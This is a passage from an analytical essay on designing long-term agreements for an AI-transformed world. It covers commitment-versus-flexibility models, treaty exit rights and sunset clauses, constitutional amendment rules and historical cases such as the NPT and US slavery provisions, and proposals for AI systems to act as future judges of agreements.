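If *β* is 0.8 and nobody's need exceeds 1.5, a tempted person with a need above 1.2 will want to spend more than any genuine need could justify, and there is no reason to let her. Amador and colleagues show that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and that this minimum should bind even some people whose requests could have been honest. The limit should be right on average for the people it affects. If needs are evenly spread from 0.5 to 1.5, it should cap spending at what an untempted person with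 a need of 1.25 would choose. This cap affects everyone whose true need is above 1, and their average need is 1.25.

A stronger temptation calls for a tighter limit. If *β* falls to 0.6, the limit should be set for a need of about 1.07, and it will affect 86 per cent of people instead of half. If the distribution of needs meets a fairly mild mathematical condition, the best rule leaves people completely free within the limit. Otherwise, more complicated rules do better.

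Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to constitutions that cap government spending. A treaty could similarly let each side depart from its obligations on its own judgement, up to the point where a bigger departure is more likely to reflect ambition than a real discovery. For example, each power might be allowed to exceed its computing limit by a tenth without explaining why.

In the model, the planner knows the range of honest needs and the strength of the temptation, people with different needs can't make payments to each other, and success is always judged by what the person wanted at the start. These assumptions cause more trouble for values than for savings. The slave-trading empires of 1750 would probably have placed abolition well outside the range of honest requests, so a rule designed to filter out bad faith would have blocked the correction they most needed.

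The answer can also change completely if needs have no upper limit. In an example from Amador and colleagues, very large needs are rare but always possible. With *β* at 0.8, the best rule allows no discretion if the chance of a need above a given size falls at least 32-fold each time that size doubles, and complete freedom if it falls more slowly. How much discretion a treaty should allow may therefore depend on how common extreme but honest moral discoveries are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

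Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Ambrus and Egorov show that the best savings contract can include a penalty for early withdrawal even though the penalty wastes money, which supports the case for exit fees. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, let the planner pay to check a claim. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule lets people choose freely up to a threshold and ask for a check if they need to go much further. A treaty would need a judge whom both sides trust to do the checking. In separate work on government budgets, Halac and Yared study shocks that persist, as a change in values usually would.

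### Exit rights in existing treaties

States rarely insist on irrevocable promises from each other. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), which draws on data on treaty withdrawals, calls clauses that permit withdrawal "pervasive". Some important treaties have no such clause, and for these the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that members may not leave.

The right to leave an agreement usually comes with conditions. According to Helfer, a departing state must act in good faith and give reasonable notice, and it normally can't drop some obligations while keeping the rest. These conditions delay leaving more than they penalize it, which gives the other members time to adjust or to persuade the state to stay.

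Arms control treaties show that an agreement can be worthwhile even if its members have the right to leave. Rosendorff and Milner found no clause letting members temporarily suspend their obligations in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But some of these agreements let a member withdraw after giving notice, and some had fixed terms. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after it had lasted thirty years.

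Rosendorff and Milner suggest that arms treaties lack escape clauses because voters and lobbies put less unexpected pressure on governments over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that briefly suspending an arms treaty does more harm than briefly suspending a trade agreement, because a country keeps the missiles it builds during the suspension, while a raised tariff can be lowered again.

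None of this proves that exit rights are harmless. States choose the terms of their treaties, so they may allow easy exit mainly where a departure would do little damage. They may also refuse to sign the most demanding agreements without easy exit, so we can't tell from the number of treaties with exit clauses how well the same agreements would have worked without them. The evidence also comes only from treaties where leaving offered no quick route to permanent control over every other country.

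A treaty on advanced AI might be credible without being irrevocable if it required enough notice before withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months, which is enough if the other side needs only three months to catch up, but useless if the departing country can gain a decisive lead in five. The notice period would have to be longer than the time the other side needs to respond, and the old limits would have to stay in force until it expired. A party could then leave without anyone's consent, but it couldn't use the treaty's protection to get ahead first.

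## Limits on an agreement's length and scope

An expiry date releases all the parties together, on a day they knew about when they signed, whereas a party that gives notice leaves alone at a time it chooses. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions include a reauthorisation clause, so that they end after perhaps 20 years unless renewed. Such sunset clauses are an old device, but they become more important if AI can make commitments permanent. He thinks they best suit decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, such as what rights to give AI systems, how to use resources in space, and possibly how to govern a project to build AGI.

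MacAskill cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, since "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Madison objected that a government that needed a fresh act of approval to survive might lapse by accident, and that property rights would be worth little if the laws behind them kept expiring.

Twenty years could also be far too long if AI speeds everything up, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If a law were set to last for as much computing as the world would do in 20 years at today's rate, and computing power doubled every year, the law would expire in just under four years. Somebody would have to measure the total, though, and a country that wanted the law to expire sooner could run its chips on pointless calculations.

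An expiry date also changes who holds the veto. In the treaty that guaranteed North and East the use of digital workers, North would gain 30 from ending the practice and East would lose 10, but East could demand a high payment because the treaty continued until both agreed to change it. With a sunset clause, the guarantee would lapse unless both agreed to continue it. East would then have to pay for North's consent, and couldn't offer enough because it would lose less from the lapse than North would gain. North could stop taking part, although East might continue the practice at home.

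A single expiry date for a whole treaty also puts its good terms at risk. If the treaty bans engineered plagues, either side can threaten to let the ban expire unless it gets its way on something else. Giving each term its own expiry date would make that threat harder to use.

### What happens when the term runs out

Moorhouse's essay for Forethought applies the idea to a deal between great powers. The United States and China might at first divide only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would help leaders who can't predict how their country's values or ways of making decisions will change, especially if they don't fully trust or understand the advice they get from AI.

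Moorhouse has two worries about such staged renegotiation. If one side is stronger when the term ends, the new terms will favor it, and the parties will lose much of what a longer deal would have secured. If both sides know that the deal will soon expire, they may race for the better bargaining position, and the deal may collapse before it ends.

Moorhouse doesn't quantify the first worry. The figures below are not his, but they are calculated from his great-power model, in which two powers compete for 10,000 units of resources and each values resources by their logarithm. Suppose the powers sign an agreement to split the resources evenly, but it will expire before either can use them. By then, one power will have become the favourite to win a race, and at signing, each is equally likely to become the favourite. They then renegotiate and divide the surplus equally.

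| Favourite's chance of winning at expiry | Favourite's new share | Other side's new share | Value to each side at signing | Loss compared with a permanent even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5,308 | 4,692 | 4,991 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5,789 | 4,211 | 4,937 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 | 59% |

These losses are the same as those from waiting to make a deal, because a treaty that expires before the prize is available leaves the prize to be negotiated later. They are tiny if power shifts a little and severe if it shifts a lot. Suppose, as in the case for waiting, that there is a 30 per cent chance that the original terms rest on mistaken values and are worth nothing. If the favourite's chance will be 0.8 at expiry, a time limit is worth having even if the parties would correct only 3 per cent of such mistakes.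 At 0.95, they would have to correct about two-thirds of them, and at 0.99 even correcting all of them would not be enough.

The treaty itself can affect how far power shifts. Energy and computing power help a country grow, so a twenty-year deal that divided them evenly would probably leave the two sides nearly equal when they renegotiated. If the deal covered only distant stars, either side could outgrow the other in the meantime. A short agreement is therefore safest when it covers the resources that confer power, even if these are a small part of what the parties eventually hope to share.

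This would also help with Moorhouse's second worry. If North secretly prepares for the talks and raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, the new terms will give it only 308 extra units. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring another 1,682, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 another 2,570. Racing brings small gains while the two are close and much larger ones once one of them is well ahead. If both prepare equally, both use up resources and neither gains anything.

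Game theorists call a related problem the last-period effect. If both sides know which year is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that year, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the beginning. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives this effect little weight because it can disappear if the parties are even slightly unsure which year is the last. A chance of renewal also helps. In North and East's repeated game, where a payoff next year is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff this year, cheating in the final year gains 1 and future cooperation is worth 18. If cheating would rule out renewal, a 6 per cent chance of renewal is enough to keep both sides honest. It would not be enough if cheating in the final year could win a decisive strategic advantage.

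A treaty could have no known final year. If an agreed lottery gave it a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, it would last 20 years on average, but neither side could time its preparations for its end. However, the treaty might end in its second year, before anyone was ready to negotiate.

### Why short terms can be easier to agree

In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Neither benefits until one side gives way. Once they agree, they must enforce the deal in a repeated game like North and East's. Patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes each side more willing to hold out for the deal it prefers.

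In one of Fearon's examples, each side loses 5 a year without an agreement. A deal brings 1 a year to the side it favours and nothing to the other. If both sides discount the future by 10 per cent a year, then even in the most wasteful equilibrium they settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discount it by 2 per cent, the average wait rises to five years.

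Fearon adds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will end on a fixed date, as when central banks agree to support a currency. Suppose, for illustration, that neither side discounts the future. With *n* years left, winning the better deal is worth *n*, and another year of deadlock costs 5. Each side will keep holding out only if the other is likely to give way at a rate of 5/*n* a year. The average wait is then one-eleventh of the time available, which is about five months if the gains last five years, about nine years if they last a hundred, and infinite if the deal is permanent.

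Successive five-year agreements over a century, with a new dispute before each, would also require nine years of bargaining in total. But cooperation would begin after five months instead of nine years, and the first few years may matter most if AI is advancing quickly.

The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when states can split the difference. He also assumes that the gains stop when the deal ends, whereas the parties to an expiring treaty expect to negotiate again. If they think the first terms will become the starting point for all later ones, they will fight over a five-year deal almost as hard as over a permanent one. An expiry date makes the first agreement easier to reach only if both sides believe that the next negotiation won't start from its terms.

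States also choose short terms when they don't know who will gain from an agreement. Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides the benefits and can then renegotiate it. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more useful a short term is. Noise, meaning changes in their fortunes unrelated to the agreement, makes a short term less useful because it makes experience harder to interpret. An intelligence explosion would bring a lot of both uncertainty and noise. A country whose economy tripled during a five-year treaty on computing might not know whether the treaty had helped or hurt it.

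Koremenos later treated expiry dates as a form of insurance. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she predicted that states would use expiry dates more when they were more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such dates were burdensome. A random sample of agreements from four areas of international relations strongly supported these predictions. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* reports Koremenos's finding that about half of international security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years. This shows that states often prefer a time limit, but it can't show that the same treaties would have worked worse without one.

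### Intelsat, Antarctica and nuclear weapons

Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, started in 1964 under interim agreements. At first an American company, Comsat, managed the system and controlled more than half of the votes. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. After five years the members began to negotiate definitive agreements, which took effect four years later. These reduced Comsat's control and ended its role as manager.

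The renegotiation went well partly because the old arrangements stayed in force until the new ones were ready, so nobody could gain by stalling until a deadline passed. The United States also needed its partners, because an international telephone network is worth little without other countries on it. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* develops the proposal and tries to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. But a country that controlled such a project might no longer need its partners by the time the interim terms ended, and would then have much less reason to give up control than the United States had in 1973.

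The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside the question of who owned the continent. It has no expiry date, but it allowed its main members to call a review conference once it had been in force for 30 years. Moorhouse says that the signatories included this provision partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be, and that it arguably made the treaty possible. Nobody called for a conference when the date came in 1991. That year the members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining. They can request a review of the protocol from 2048, 50 years after it took effect.

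The members used what they had learned to make the agreement stricter, and set the next review further away. The choice was fairly safe, since a later generation can lift a ban on mining but can't restore a mined continent. The members also gave up little, because nobody was making money from Antarctic minerals. The case is therefore little evidence of whether two powers would renew their restraint over something that either badly wanted.

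The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but according to Onderco, America's European allies objected. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind in a new technology, and an Italian delegate warned that future generations would burst out of an "iron corset". Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with members free to leave at the end of each term if they gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. The final text set a term of 25 years, apparently because the nuclear age was itself barely 25 years old.

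The treaty came into force in 1970, and by 1995 the European allies had stopped objecting to it. The United States had given them military aid and credible guarantees of protection, and opinion in several countries had turned against nuclear weapons. The resistance now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers hadn't disarmed as promised. Some critics wanted to keep pressure on those powers by extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods. The names suggest that under a "green-light" version, each new period would have needed a vote to start it, while under a "red-light" version, it would have started unless members voted to stop it. The members made the treaty permanent instead.

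The critics had less leverage than an ordinary sunset clause would have given them. The text required the conference to choose between an indefinite extension and one or more further fixed periods, and didn't mention ending the treaty. Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* disputed a claim by some developing countries that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. A threat to let it lapse would also have been hard to believe, since most non-nuclear states benefit when their neighbours stay non-nuclear too.

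Since then, members have had to press for disarmament at review conferences, where any one of them can block a joint statement. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail. Horovitz and Schneider (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, report that the nuclear powers were largely unwilling there to restate old pledges or accept new limits. They still judge the treaty resilient, because almost every government wants to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Of more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them today. Making the treaty permanent seems to have preserved this limit on the spread of nuclear weapons while reducing the pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm.

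The treaty lets members withdraw, so "permanent" here doesn't mean irrevocable. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that even Germany, which accepted further restrictions at reunification, could lawfully withdraw in certain circumstances.

New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, had a fixed term and could be extended only once. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Horovitz and Schneider note that treaties had capped these forces since 1972, and that many observers now fear a three-way arms race with China. The expiry date wasn't the only problem, since Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. But once the treaty had ended, restoring limits required both governments to agree on a new treaty at a time when they agreed on very little.

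### How short commitments become long ones

A commitment that needs renewal can also become permanent. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years. By then parliament had no opposition members left, and it renewed the law in 1937 and 1939.

This resembles MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. Whether they keep power forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the risk is always 10 per cent per term, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, and they will eventually lose power. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves with every term, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

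Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives reasons to expect such attempts during an intelligence explosion. Leaders would face new dangers, such as widely available biological weapons, and might introduce mass surveillance as a temporary protection, which would also help them stay in power. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have more to gain by staying. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

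He also describes a hopeful version of the same process. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), where "viatopia" means a society on track towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be, he imagines the country leading in AI pausing frontier development for a month as an intelligence explosion begins. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and then several more. They would have better information and AI advice than anybody has now when deciding how long to pause. His global constitutional convention could start just as small, with a month to write a constitution that might last only a year, and a little reflection might be enough to show people that they needed more.

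A one-month pause is much easier to achieve than one that lasts decades, since the leading country could declare it alone and still be ahead afterwards. But it couldn't keep renewing the pause alone, because a country with a six-month lead can pause for only six months in total before rivals that don't pause catch up. Longer reflection would need an enforceable treaty.

Jacob Watts, a reader who replied to MacAskill, pointed out that the two processes aren't really alike, because rulers who extend their power want the same thing throughout, while people who deliberate may change what they want. There is therefore less reason to expect each round of deliberation to lead to a longer one. He also observed that adopting a constitution for a month, then one for a year, and so on, would be a gradual slide into lock-in.

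The halving example helps to separate the two cases. A renewable constitution remains temporary if a refusal to renew it is as likely in the tenth round as in the first. It is becoming permanent if each round makes refusal harder, because institutions, careers and property have grown up around it or because its supporters control the vote. Counting renewals isn't enough to tell which is happening. But a steady chance of refusal ends good settlements along with bad ones. A ban on engineered plagues with a 10 per cent chance of lapsing at each renewal would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals.

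Another reader, OscarD, raised the political difficulty that people who want AI to advance quickly may regard a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. MacAskill's argument shows that some supporters of a pause do hope for that. OscarD didn't think supporters should hide their reasoning. They could reassure opponents by requiring a larger majority for each extension, but this would also make it easier to end a pause that everyone still needed.

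### Limits on what the parties can pledge

An agreement can also limit the damage from mistakes by covering less. Moorhouse thinks a cap on how much people can stake may be the most robust safeguard for private deals. If nobody could stake more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, even the most foolish deal would leave them with 90 per cent. Under a similar cap, the Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers for almost nothing would have kept nearly all of them.

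How much people lose under a cap depends on why they want to trade. Ava's deal with Ben about the totalist view almost doubled her expected impact, from 545 to about 1,040. With a 10 per cent cap, Ben could promise her only 5 of his 50 units. Her expected impact would then rise only to 594, and she would lose nine-tenths of the gain.

The result is very different for two rivals who mainly fear losing everything. Moorhouse proposes the cap for individuals, but if the winner in his great-power model had to give the loser a tenth of the prize, the winner would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000. Before the race, that prospect is worth about 3,000 units to each side, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. A small pledge therefore gives them most of the benefit of an even split. It is also easier to enforce, because a winner that broke its word would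 increase its holdings by a ninth instead of doubling them. But if the two raced for the larger share, they would still face the danger and waste of the race.

If the cap applied afresh to whatever people had left after each deal, seven deals could take more than half of their original claim. A cap on selling also doesn't limit buying, so a rich buyer could still collect a tenth of everybody's future. Moorhouse mentions a cap on how much any one person can own as an alternative, but preventing a concentration of power would probably require both caps.

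He also considers requiring people to pass a test before making such deals. The test might check that they understood the stakes and, ideally, that they were reflective and not acting on impulse. He expects disagreement about where to set the bar, as there is over assisted dying and organ donation. A test could have protected Russians who didn't know what a share was, but not those who understood and needed money for food. Passing a test also doesn't show that someone's values will last. It wouldn't have stopped Bob, who understood the insurance he bought from Annie and regretted it only because he later came to care about other people. Nobody is in a position to test the governments whose deals would matter most.

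Early deals could also settle who owns resources but not how the owners will use them. North and East could divide the galaxy and let their descendants decide how to live in it. This leaves more room for moral progress, but it also rules out some of the best bargains. Tomasik's ecologists and animal welfarists both gained because they agreed on how to manage wild ecosystems. A deal that only divided the land between them would not have helped the animals in the ecologists' half.

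Moorhouse would also accept some restrictions on use, to stop owners from building weapons or doing what others regard as grave wrongs. A ban on weapons protects the agreement, because an owner with a large enough arsenal could take the other half of the galaxy. A ban on grave wrongs requires the parties to say now what those are. If they don't, each could fill its half with digital workers who can't refuse an order, and the other would have no right to object.

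## Who may revise an agreement: amendment rules, courts and AI judges

A country that sees nothing wrong with how it treats its digital workers will veto any amendment that would free them. Its treaty partner can overcome the veto only if both countries agreed at the start to let someone else change the terms, such as a majority of a larger group, a court or an AI system. Each country would then risk being bound by rules it opposed. People first debated this problem in terms of generations, because everyone grows up under laws that others made.

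### What one generation may impose on the next

In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson compared generations to independent nations, which cannot run up debts in each other's names. He based his 19-year term on this comparison and on the naturalist Buffon's table of deaths. From the table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, after which the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa, paying no interest for 19 years and spending the money on food and drink. Jefferson denied that later generations of French people would owe Genoa anything.

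Jefferson thought the power to repeal a law was worth much less to later generations than an expiry date. Factions, bribery and unequal representation all obstruct repeal, so a law can stay in force long after most people have turned against it.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invader, also benefit later generations, and he thought his own country's debt was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. Nineteen years might be too short to repay either kind. His test was whether the living owe more than the dead left them. He also thought Jefferson's argument threatened majority rule. No law of nature makes a minority obey a majority, he argued, so in theory people must first have agreed to that rule unanimously, and nobody born later took part. Unless silence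 can count as consent, every newcomer would have to approve the whole system.

Madison's test suits AI-enforced treaties fairly well. A treaty that prevents a war gives later generations a benefit worth the obligation, while one that guarantees a supply of obedient digital workers may mostly pass on a wrong. His appeal to silent consent is a poor fit, because silence is weak evidence of consent when an enforcer would ignore any objection. Jefferson's term depends on people dying. If the signatories live indefinitely, they can become a minority only through population growth, which would take 35 years at 2 per cent a year. By then they may have designed the newcomers to agree with them.

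The political theorist Stephen Holmes took Madison's side in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which let people say things they otherwise couldn't. A generation that had to decide how to vote before it could vote on anything would have less freedom than one that inherited a procedure. Jon Elster had earlier described constitutions as a society's way of tying itself to the mast, like Ulysses. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, because constitution writers are usually trying to bind other people. Ulysses also had a crew to hold him to his orders, while a society has nobody outside itself to do that. An AI enforcer could fill that role, which makes Elster's point about binding other people more serious.

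### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's 19 years is close to the life expectancy of actual constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. The average one lasted 17 years, and about 7 per cent lasted less than two. They estimated that only 19 per cent would last 50 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. According to their fuller 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than 19 years. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton listed just 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, that had reached 100 years.

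Elkins and colleagues attribute these deaths to the choices of leaders who want more power than the text allows. Such a leader can obey the constitution, amend it by its own rules, or throw it out. Wars, coups and other crises increase the temptation. If amendment is easy, fewer leaders need to throw the text out. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution that is easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is harder to amend by the same margin. Constitutions that let a court interpret them and review laws have about a two-fifths lower risk of replacement in any year. The researchers also suggest that a rigid constitution may do well while technology and society change slowly, and badly when they change fast.

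A constitution can last, however, because leaders can loosen its limits on them instead of discarding it. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their term limits relaxed by amendment, and their constitutions survived. If an agreement is meant to restrain its strongest member, those amendments should count as failures.

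Norway is an example of easy amendment working well. Its 1814 constitution barred Jews and Jesuits from the country and limited the vote to property holders and civil servants. Parliament admitted Jews in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956, and by 1913 it had extended the vote to nearly all adults over 25, including women. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in a parliament elected after it was proposed. Ginsburg and Melton report 316 amendments in 67 different years. Although the text forbids any change to its "spirit", Norwegians have turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary democracy.

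The United States has kept its constitution even longer, although its amendment procedure is much harder. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) treats the US case as an outlier, comparing it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking and eating about two pounds of chocolate a week.

Other scholars have questioned whether the written rule matters as much as these numbers suggest. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) reports that Epstein and Martin severely criticised the statistical methods. It also describes a rule that doesn't work as intended. To give the people a say, Greece requires an election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment, but voters choose parties for other reasons, so the election mainly causes delay. Ginsburg and Melton changed their own view in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), where they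 found that a country's habits of amending predict change better than its formal rule does.

The political scientist George Tsebelis disagrees. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, he studies 103 democracies and finds that strict amendment rules lead to fewer or less important amendments, while lax rules may or may not lead to more. He expects this because strict rules can block changes people want, but people may not want changes even when the rules are lax. If he is right, designers have much more control over how firmly they lock in a provision than over whether anyone will later correct it.

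The data also come from a period when people could always discard a constitution they couldn't amend. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivians adopted a new one in 1831. An AI system that enforced a treaty would remove that option, so the kinds of change that coups, revolutions and new constitutions have brought since 1789 would all have to come through the amendment procedure.

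### The American bargain over slavery

The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause until then. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had threatened that their states would stay out of the union without such a guarantee. A committee at the Philadelphia convention proposed a limit of 1800, and the delegates extended it to 1808. Madison objected that twenty years was long enough for the trade to do all the harm anyone could fear from it.

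Congress banned the import of enslaved people at the first opportunity. Jefferson, by then president, signed the ban in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808. But South Carolina had reopened its ports to the trade in 1803, and ships brought nearly 40,000 Africans there in the four years before the ban took effect. The time limit did allow a correction, though partly because the ban suited some of the slaveholders it restrained. Slaveholders in states such as Virginia supported it because they sold people to the Deep South and gained when imports stopped.

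Slavery itself had no time limit, and the ordinary amendment rule, which requires the approval of three-quarters of the states, protected it. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, and any nine states could block an amendment. If all 15 had held out, abolishing slavery by amendment would have required a country of 60 states, ten more than it has today. The constitution also counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so counting enslaved people, who had the strongest reason to want a revision, gave more votes to those who opposed it.

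In March 1861 Congress offered the slave states further protection through the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that gave Congress power over slavery within a state. Williams condemns it as an irrevocable mistake. The Senate approved it by 24 votes to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed, and Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the protection irrevocable. None of the seven states that had already left came back. The offer added little, since the slave states could already block abolition. Much of the quarrel was about whether slavery could spread to the western territories, which the amendment didn't cover.

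The promise might not have held anyway. The amendment didn't expressly protect itself from repeal, so a later generation could perhaps have repealed it and then abolished slavery. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that under the American rules, people can amend any rule as long as they follow the procedure. The drafters could have used an AI enforcer to prevent repeal, which would have made the offer more credible but also far worse.

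The United States abolished slavery in December 1865, when Georgia became the 27th of 36 states to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment, meeting the three-quarters requirement. Eight of those 27 were former Confederate states with new governments formed under Union control. The amendment rule worked only after a war had broken the bloc that could veto amendments. Defenders of the original bargain can argue that there would have been no union without it, and that a separate southern country might have kept importing enslaved people for longer. Nobody can rule that out, but it supports the twenty-year clause and hardly supports the indefinite protection.

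### Majorities and blocs

A treaty with many members could let a majority revise it. Suppose nine countries share a treaty, and each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a change that corrects a mistake and a 30 per cent chance of supporting one that makes things worse. If they judge independently, the chance that either kind of change passes depends heavily on the number of votes required.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a bad change passes |
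|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

Requiring six votes seems a good compromise if countries judge independently, since it stops nearly all the bad changes and still lets through almost three-quarters of the good ones. But countries with common interests don't judge independently. If four of the nine profit from a practice and always vote together, the other five can never end it under this rule. The American rule had the same weakness. Lowering the requirement to five votes would let the other five end the practice, but the four might then refuse to join the agreement.

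Two powers on their own can't decide by majority, because their votes will be either unanimous or tied. North and East could give votes to other countries, though neither is likely to let small states decide its share of the future. They might accept outside votes on narrower matters, such as how owners may treat the minds they create. For anything else, they would need a third party with authority to decide.

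### Changed circumstances and new moral rules

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains international law's two general rules that allow a treaty to end against the wishes of one of its parties when the treaty has no clause for this. One of them, Article 62, covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state can't use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

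The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty because circumstances had changed. Iceland tried the argument in a dispute over fishing limits and lost in 1973, and Hungary lost in 1997. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. It argued that communism had since collapsed, that the project no longer made economic sense, and that people knew more about the environmental damage. The court replied that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that allowed the parties to take account of it. It wanted to limit the plea to exceptional cases, because treaties would otherwise be unstable.

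The European Court of Justice was more lenient in 1998, when it let the European Community suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia after that country had broken up in a civil war, though it checked only whether the Community had made an obvious error. If Article 62 requires something like the collapse of a state, a party that has merely come to see the treaty as wrong has little hope of using it.

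Article 64 comes closer to providing for moral progress. If a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void. A peremptory norm is one that the community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The usual examples include the bans on slavery, genocide and torture.

The International Court of Justice has never struck down a treaty under this article either. Perhaps the clearest use of the idea came in 1993, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a 1762 agreement between the Dutch authorities in Suriname and the Saramaka, a community that had escaped from slavery. The Saramaka had promised to capture later runaways and return them. The judges said that any such treaty would now be void. The 1762 agreement closely resembles the agreement that two slave-trading empires might have made in 1750. However, the ruling freed nobody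 because slavery in Suriname had ended 130 years earlier.

These rules can have effects that don't appear in court rulings, since a state may agree to renegotiate because it fears losing a case. Still, the delay in the Saramaka case follows from how Article 64 works. A norm becomes peremptory only after almost every state has accepted it, and by then few governments still want to enforce a treaty that violates it. If North alone has concluded that the digital workers suffer, it cannot invoke Article 64.

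### Asking a future AI system

Moorhouse would let judges intervene much sooner. His Forethought essay on early agreements notes that courts can undo a contract for duress, certain mistakes or shockingly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. He suggests voiding a deal if a party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. Society might apply this rule to old deals as its understanding improved, with AI helping human judges. Or the parties could write their own clause cancelling the deal if an agreed future model decided that they had conceived it badly. Moorhouse calls the second version an easy win. He recognises that it doesn't help the most vulnerable, who may never ask for such a clause, so he would consider making it compulsory for some or all deals.

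He describes the procedure in the most detail for private bets on moral questions, such as Ava and Ben's. North and East could adapt it to their treaty on digital workers.

North and East would first have to choose a model to act as judge. Moorhouse suggests one from a developer that both sides roughly trust, perhaps a future model that could draw on whatever people had learned in the meantime. He thinks AI judges may have advantages over human ones, including no personal ties to the parties, biases that are easier to audit, and a reputation built by answering many similar questions. But if the treaty names a developer instead of a particular model, whoever controls that company in twenty years will influence the verdict. North and East might each nominate a model and let the two nominees select a third, as human arbitrators often do.

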